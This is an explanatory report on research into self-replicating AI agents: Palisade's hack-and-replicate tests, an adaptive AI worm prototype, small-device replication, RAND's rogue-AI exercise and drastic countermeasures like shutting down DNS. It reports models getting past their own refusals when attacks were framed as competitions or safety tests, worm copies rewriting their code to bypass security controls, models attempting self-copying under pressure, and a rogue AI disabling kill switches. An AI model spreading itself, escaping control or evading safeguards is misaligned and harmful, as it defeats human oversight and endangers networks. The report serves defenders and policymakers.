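A language model is much harder to copy than a worm like Conficker. Its weights can fill more than 100 gigabytes, and running them usually takes a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. The copy also needs a harness, the ordinary software that turns the model's text into actions on a computer and sends the results back to the model.

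### Palisade's chain of four computers

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues) on 7 May 2026. The researchers told an agent to break into a named server, take the login details stored there and install a working copy of an AI model. They had built each server's web application with a single flaw that was fairly easy to exploit. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

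| Model directing the attack | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 | 33% |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times, so it succeeded in only 7 percent of all runs. But its refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could bypass them by presenting the attack as a hacking competition or a safety test.

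The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models could not, because their developers keep the weights on their own servers. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen's weights instead, so the 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 measures how well it could break in and set up another developer's model.

In one run, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and did not intervene again. It copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy broke into a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy broke into one in India, all within 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each target had a different security flaw. The researchers had set up every machine so that the agent could find the next one, and they ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

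At the 33 percent success rate of the main tests, only about one chain in 27 would get through three targets on the first attempt. But a real worm could keep trying, so a low success rate would slow it down more than stop it.

### A worm that worked out each attack

WannaCry broke into computers through a single Windows flaw, so one fix from Microsoft kept it out. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a prototype worm that examines each computer and works out an attack for it.

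The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated office servers, workstations and small connected devices. On average, the worm started copies of itself on 20.4 machines and took about five days to reach half the network. It was slow because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Only 44 percent of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but other copies could retry the same machine in a different way.

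The worm used an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. It was designed to install this model on any infected machine with a GPU, and infected machines without one would send their queries to those that had it. The main runs did not fully test this design, because the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs. In a separate test, the worm installed the model and started a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

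The worm could also use newly published security advisories. Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, and the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them. Owners had two months to install Microsoft's fix before WannaCry struck, but they might have less time against a worm like this.

### Real television boxes and simulated devices

Few household devices contain the kind of GPU these two experiments needed. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported Anthropic's tests of whether small models could spread across cheap devices instead. They ran a model on real devices but tested the copying on simulated ones.

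| | Real devices | Simulated devices |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each | 8 cloud computers imitating Android devices |
| Task | Run one model split across all the boxes | Copy a worm from one device to the others and set up a working model on each |
| Model | Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters | GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model |
| Result | It ran at 0.39 tokens a second | It reached all 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials |

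In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the television boxes were too small for it, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). No AI copied itself from one box to another, so switching off that server would have stopped the spread, as with the control server of an early botnet.

The television boxes were also very slow. Together they ran the model at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which is about 43 minutes for 1,000 tokens. If an attack took 300 requests to the model and each answer were 500 tokens long, the boxes would need about four and a half days to write the answers. A copy of the whole system would need another 15 boxes. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to have a "doubling time of days".

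Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success at this set-up task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent. Zhou and Freeman estimated from past progress that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, but they called the estimate rough.

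The smallest models still make basic errors. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) gave a model with 1 billion parameters a list of three household devices it was allowed to control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

### Soft targets and simplified tests

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusion. He objected that the researchers' own testing software started the programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. In his view, the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what its title suggested. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a writer at The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic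 and called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Zhou and Freeman had already conceded much of this in their paper. They called the result an upper bound because of the missing login and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer is right that they did not show a small model spreading by itself. The agents in the Palisade and Toronto studies had to break in, so his point about the login doesn't apply there, but those agents relied on powerful GPUs. None of the three studies showed AI breaking into cheap devices and then running on them without outside help.

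The targets in the other two studies were also poorly defended. Palisade's servers had no firewall or intrusion detection, and each stored login details where a real website rarely would. Every machine on the Toronto network had at least one weakness, lacked antivirus software, and could reach every other machine.

Air and colleagues answer that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that AI's hacking ability is improving independently. They concede that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory, and they did not test this. Guan and colleagues blame most failed attacks on their small model's faulty code and expect better models to make fewer mistakes. That expectation is reasonable, but better code would not help a worm on a machine with no route to another.

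In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts told Live Science that they worried less about AI getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks. In all three studies, people had told the AI to spread.

### What each copy needs from somebody else

In *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Landymore quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warning that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. How true this is depends on what the copies need but cannot supply themselves.

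| Design | Who could cut it off | What they would have to know | What is left to sinkhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a hosted model | The company that runs the model | Which requests come from the agent | All its requests, which already go to that company |
| Downloads its weights from a public site | The site, but only for new copies | Which model it downloads | Download requests, mixed with those of ordinary users |
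| Carries its weights with it | The owners of infected machines, their networks and cloud companies | Which machines are infected | Nothing, unless the copies also contact a shared address |

None of these defenders would need to know who launched the agent.

An agent that calls a hosted model copies only its instructions and harness to each new machine. One participant in the discussion of *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects early replicators to work this way and to use the leading commercial models. The company that runs the model can disable the account or access key the agent uses. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes how the company disrupted cyber operations that used its Claude models. It tracked the people behind them under internal labels, which don't require knowing their real names.

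This company would be in a stronger position than the Conficker Working Group was, because it already receives the agent's messages and writes the replies. In principle, it could make the model tell every copy to shut down, as the FBI did with Coreflood's exit command. That would raise the same question of who may send commands to a stranger's computer. Some harnesses might also ignore the instruction.

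But the agent might be using a stolen key. Guan and colleagues prevented their worm from using any keys it found, but they expect a future worm could. Disabling a stolen key also cuts off the customer it belongs to. If the agent holds keys for several companies, it can keep running until all of them disable the keys. After Shai-Hulud, defenders would also want to check what the agent does when a key stops working.

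Some of Palisade's agents downloaded weights from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it. The site could remove the file or refuse large downloads from unknown users, which would stop any new copy that had no other source. But copies already running have their weights and could pass them on, as most of Palisade's agents did. Removing a popular model would also take it away from lawful users, and other sites might still offer it. A registry could only take the whole site offline, which would repeat Microsoft's No-IP mistake on a larger scale.

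The site's download records could still help find victims. The larger Qwen model's weights are about 119 gigabytes, so a thousand copies would download 119 terabytes. Most of the recorded addresses would belong to ordinary users, but if a hospital's web server had downloaded an AI model, it might be worth calling the hospital. The site could also replace the file with a harmless one. A careful author would guard against that by having each copy check the file's hash, much as Conficker checked its updates.

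A self-replicating AI that carries its own weights doesn't need an outside company to supply its model, and it leaves a domain registry nothing to seize. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a worm like the Toronto prototype could keep running even after defenders had removed the attacker or the first server. It adds that patching, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and dividing networks into separate parts would still block the worm's routes. Defenders can take these measures without knowing who is behind the worm, but they have to do so network by network. Cloud companies could do some of this faster because they can switch off the machines they rent out.

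Defenders can also look for signs that the weights are being copied. At 100 megabits a second, transferring 119 gigabytes takes more than two and a half hours. Companies that work with AI routinely move files this large, so the transfer would stand out more on a hospital's network than on theirs.

Another weak point of the Toronto worm is its need for GPUs to run its model. Only 5 of the 33 machines in the laboratory network were supposed to have them. If defenders isolated every GPU machine the worm could reach, the remaining copies would have no model to direct them. Guan and colleagues write that disabling any group of infected machines would not neutralise the worm, because the others would share out the work, but machines without GPUs could not take over running the model. The worm also installed ordinary software packages on the machines it infected. The laboratory supplied these from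 a local store, but a worm outside the laboratory might have to download them from the internet, which a network's owner could block.

### What a week of delay costs

If the number of copies doubles every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies it by

2^(*t*/*d*)

Anthropic's estimate of "days" does not give an exact value for *d*, so the table uses several values for a delay of one week. OpenAI took that long to recognise the agents as its own after Hugging Face shut them out in July. If *d* is 3, for example, a week contains 7/3 ≈ 2.33 doublings, which means growth by a factor of 2^2.33, or about 5.

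The last column gives the share of copies, 1 − 2^(−1/*d*), that defenders would have to remove every day just to keep the number constant.

| Doubling time | 1,000 copies after a week | Daily removal needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 128,000 | 50% |
| 2 days | 11,300 | 29% |
| 3 days | 5,000 | 21% |
| 5 days | 2,600 | 13% |
| 7 days | 2,000 | 9% |

Asking owners to clean their machines would not achieve these removal rates. Conficker infections in the median country fell by only about 0.13 percent a day. New infections offset some of the cleanup, so owners were cleaning machines somewhat faster than that, but still at a rate far below 9 percent a day.

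The formula assumes that copies never run out of machines to infect. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one copy would become almost 17 million within a day, but only a small fraction of internet servers have suitable GPUs. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* mentions a public simulator of such a worst case.

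The Toronto worm did not follow the formula even at the start. It took over machines at a roughly steady rate, then slowed as only the difficult ones remained, so a delay added to the number of infected machines rather than multiplying it. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show how a worm would grow on the internet.

Defenders lengthen the doubling time whenever they block a route, and the copies may shorten it by learning, as Anthropic's small models did from their notes. The formula counts only copies, though a single copy in a hospital may do more harm than a thousand on television boxes.

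Defenders suffer these losses only if they wait. A company that disables an access key within an hour loses almost nothing, even if it takes months to find out who was using it. If a replicator carries its own weights, finding the infected machines is more likely than finding the culprit to delay defenders.

### A program that is also the actor

When defenders blocked Conficker's domains, a person had to write a new version and find a way to deliver it. Copies of the Toronto worm several times rewrote their own code, without being told to, after an attack or an attempt to copy themselves had failed. Some of these changes were meant to get past security controls on the machine.

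Kill switches are less dependable against a program that can rewrite its own code, because it could remove a check like WannaCry's or break it by accident. Guan and colleagues therefore contained their worm from outside the infected virtual machines. They blocked outgoing traffic on the host computers, where the worm could not reach the controls. They also used a cryptographic check to prevent anyone from accidentally running the worm outside the laboratory.

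An AI replicator contains a model as well as ordinary code, and identifying that model can help defenders even if nobody knows who launched the replicator. If the model is hosted, they know which company to contact. If it is open-weight, they can download it and test how it behaves. They might learn that it handles Windows commands badly, as the Toronto worm's model did, or that it keeps trying a password after the owner has changed it.

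But a model does not behave the same way every time. The larger Qwen model refused 62 percent of Palisade's runs against the first target, none against the second and 78 percent at the third stage. Users can also change an open-weight model. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its safety controls and retrain it for a particular task. The harness also affects what a model can do, and Guan and colleagues credit theirs with enabling a fairly weak model to spread. Defenders can therefore use laboratory tests to estimate what a replicator is likely to do, but not to predict each action.

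Defenders could also try to mislead self-replicating AI about which machines it has already taken over. Copies of the Toronto worm skipped machines that another copy had taken over. If defenders could imitate the sign that copies look for, they might protect healthy machines, much as the broken versions of WannaCry may have kept the original out. This method would fail if the copies identified themselves with a secret key. The Toronto experiments did not test it because their network had no active defenders.

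A population of replicators might even change without any of its members planning it. Hintze (*Self-Replicating Language Models*, 2026) let small language models reproduce in several ways, including by copying their weights with random changes. Selection improved the models and fitted them to narrow tasks. It also favoured lower rates of change, and a language model can reduce its own rate to zero, which might end its evolution. Hintze found that the leading large models can write such small replicators, but that a large model still can't feasibly reproduce by teaching a new one, for both technical and economic reasons.

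Finding the person who launched a replicator would still be useful, because that person might have its instructions, its harness and a list of the first machines it entered. But an arrest would not stop the copies already running, which might keep finding new methods without their author.

An AI system might also begin to copy itself on its own initiative, without a person launching it. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure from their work. They also cite Britain's AI Security Institute, which by late 2025 had seen no spontaneous attempt in its tests, even though models' measured ability to replicate had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years. Defenders who found a replicating AI today would therefore have good reason to suspect that a person had launched it,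 but they could disable its keys and isolate its machines before they knew whether that was true.

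## RAND's rogue AI exercise: when officials needed to know who was responsible

A company can disable a stolen access key without knowing whether a criminal, a state or an AI system is using it, but a president deciding whether to retaliate for an attack needs to know who or what carried it out. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants dealt with this problem in Robot Insurgency, a crisis exercise by the American research organisation RAND. They played the National Security Council's principals, the heads of departments and agencies who advise the president on security.

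### Two meetings, a week apart

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months from spring 2025, with different participants each time. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth session included only officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts.

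At the first meeting, participants learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them.

In all four sessions, participants wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and disconnect threatened infrastructure. They doubted that the government could do this on a large scale, and they did not know which systems were most at risk. Because they had nothing better, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

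In the second meeting, set a week later, participants had confirmation that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories, without communicating or showing any clear motive. Every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. They also wanted backups for essential services and close cooperation with companies and other countries, including China. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks needed for that cooperation.

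### Why China's role decided the response

At the first meeting, participants recommended very different things depending on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China's government | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
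| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise its forces near Taiwan while asking China for help in protecting the world's networks. If officials wrongly blamed China at the first meeting, they could lose the partner they needed at the second. Participants also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses.

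Officials could choose between these responses without identifying the culprit. Ruling out China would have settled the largest question, because the responses in the other two cases both involved working with China.

But an attack could fit two rows of the table. OpenAI owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 but had not ordered the attack. If a Chinese company's agents escaped in the same way, they would be both Chinese and out of control. Treating the incident as an act of war could antagonise the company best placed to switch the agents off. Participants wanted a way to establish who owned the agents and whether an attack was deliberate, which would help here.

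After a week, the exercise also identified the culprit with certainty. Formal attribution of WannaCry took seven months, and attribution of the Hugging Face intrusion was quick only because OpenAI came forward. The exercise did not test how officials would decide if they knew only the probable culprit, as they might in a real crisis.

Participants in every session wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to create one for AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). American officials who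 had not yet established the source of an attack could use a channel to ask whether it came from China. They might not believe the answer, but China could still offer technical details that they could check.

### Which measures could go ahead

Participants also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning measures that made sense whoever was responsible, and named the first three in the table below. They treated the choice between confronting China and cooperating with it as dependent on attribution. Smith and colleagues did not sort the remaining measures, so the table sorts them by what each would require.

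| Measure | Does it depend on who is responsible? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications | No | Participants' own list |
| Isolate data centres that may be compromised | No | Participants' own list |
| Plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles | No | Participants' own list |
| Restore essential services from backups | No | Inferred |
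| Set up communications that the attacker cannot reach | No | Inferred |
| Deter other states from exploiting the crisis | Partly, because threatening China could cost its cooperation | Inferred |
| Mobilise forces against China | Yes | Participants' discussion |
| Ask China to help lock down networks | Yes | Participants' discussion |
| Try to communicate with a rogue AI | Yes | Inferred |

The measures that can go ahead before officials know who is responsible mostly act on a country's own machines, while those that must wait target whoever caused the attack or another government.

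Even a "no-regret" measure can do harm. If officials isolate a data centre that turns out to be clean, its customers lose service. Participants knew that emergency measures could do economic and social damage, and they asked for estimates of that damage, which they lacked.

Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and other connected machines. A switch that worked remotely would need authentication, which WannaCry's kill switch lacked, or an attacker could turn off the machines that a country depends on. Two groups discussed the risks to security and civil rights, and the difficulty of getting many companies to take part. Some of those companies would be abroad, because the United States imports many of its robots.

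Participants also disagreed about what to ask of the public, even when they knew that a rogue AI was responsible. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, but others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

### How far the exercise can be trusted

The exercise gives good reason to think attribution matters for foreign policy. The issue came up in all four sessions, and officials in a real crisis would also face the conflict between confronting China and seeking its help.

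However, the exercise's design made the question of who was responsible hard to avoid. RAND asked participants how to respond when they did not know whom to blame, and gave them the roles of people who advise on war and diplomacy. Hospital network managers facing the same attack would probably have talked more about which machines to disconnect. RAND's observers identified the main themes from notes and did not report how many participants supported each measure.

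RAND had also written the second meeting's events in advance. In that script, the agents had spread regardless of what participants had recommended a week earlier, so the exercise cannot show whether the "no-regret" measures would have contained them. Girven, a RAND researcher, describes the aim of the wider series as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues suggest that future exercises could include a tool for rapid attribution, to test whether it changes participants' decisions.

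In a later set of exercises, officials knew what sort of attacker they faced but still had much to decide. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Participants debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and had to decide how to protect infrastructure and whether to share intelligence with potential adversaries. They wanted governments to agree in advance on what would trigger an emergency response. Such a trigger could depend on the damage rather than on who caused it.

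### Shutting down the internet

Some participants in Robot Insurgency feared that an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread so widely. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines the most drastic measures, considering only those that might work worldwide and that the United States could perhaps take quickly on its own. Vermeer, who co-wrote the exercise, told Vox that in discussions of catastrophic AI, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

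One such option is to shut down the domain name system (DNS) at its root. Thirteen root servers, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world, tell resolvers where to find the servers for .com and every other top-level domain. Twelve organisations run them. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this may be the most workable way to attempt a shutdown. It would take effect gradually:

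1. At first, most lookups would still succeed, because resolvers remember where the .com servers are.
2. As those stored answers expired, resolvers would contact the root servers again and get no reply. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after a day.
3. Network administrators who had kept a copy of the root's records could continue to look up names.
4. A program that already knew another machine's numerical address could connect to it without looking up a name at all.

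Vermeer doubts the plan mainly because of the last step. People need domain names because they cannot remember long numbers, but a capable AI could store the addresses of its other copies. In 2009, machines infected with Conficker C could already find one another by trying addresses at random. The United States would also have to control all twelve operators at the same time, and the shutdown would at best contain the AI without removing it from any computer.

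An AI that calls a hosted model or downloads its weights from a public site might depend more on the DNS, but the company hosting the model or weights could take far narrower action than interfering with the DNS.

Vermeer also considers attacking the routes that data takes. Networks use the border gateway protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. If the largest international networks all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable, even to a program that knew the right addresses. This avoids the main objection to a DNS shutdown, but most of these networks are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems might also reverse the change automatically, and a capable AI might set up other routes through smaller networks.

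Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. There are more than 1,500 exchange points worldwide, where networks pass traffic to one another. Disabling the largest 10 to 20, along with important groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. But satellites and companies' private connections would remain, and Vermeer thinks it's impossible to disconnect the internet completely and quickly enough to help.

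### Nuclear pulses and hunter programs

The most destructive option would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to create electromagnetic pulses. Vermeer assumes that each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take 150 explosions. Buildings might still protect many computers, and the damage to power grids could hurt people more than the AI.

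Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. The pulse would damage electronics no matter who caused the crisis, but attribution would still matter because the United States would first have to convince those countries that its target was a rogue AI.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools might have a better chance, though they remain speculative. One type would copy itself onto infected machines and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find the rogue AI and delete it. Both would run on strangers' computers, which raises the same question of consent as the FBI's deletion of PlugX, and the software would be far less predictable.

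Ideally, a tool that used up computing power would have a kill switch so that people could stop it after the crisis. But Vermeer warns that the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Requiring a signed command would make that harder, provided the AI could not steal the key.

### A few names or the whole system

The Conficker Working Group interfered with domain names without needing to know the culprit, and a government could shut down the DNS without knowing the culprit either. The group tried to block as many as 50,000 names a day, but almost nobody except the worm's author wanted them. A root shutdown would eventually affect nearly every name in use. Microsoft's faulty takeover of No-IP's domains accidentally cut off millions of names, and a root shutdown would cause similar harm on a much larger scale.

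Analysing the worm's code allowed the working group to target it precisely. A root shutdown requires no such analysis, which might make it tempting when defenders know little about an AI. But it could harm the public by keeping every computer from fetching security updates, as Conficker did to the machines it infected.

Between these extremes, authorities could disconnect particular networks or cut the power to a group of data centres. Vermeer left these measures out of his analysis because they lack global reach, but he thinks they are likely to be critical to an overall strategy. Defenders would need to know where the AI is running, but not who launched it. They would also need agreements with the companies and governments that control those sites, which Vermeer argues should be made before a crisis, while there is time to negotiate.
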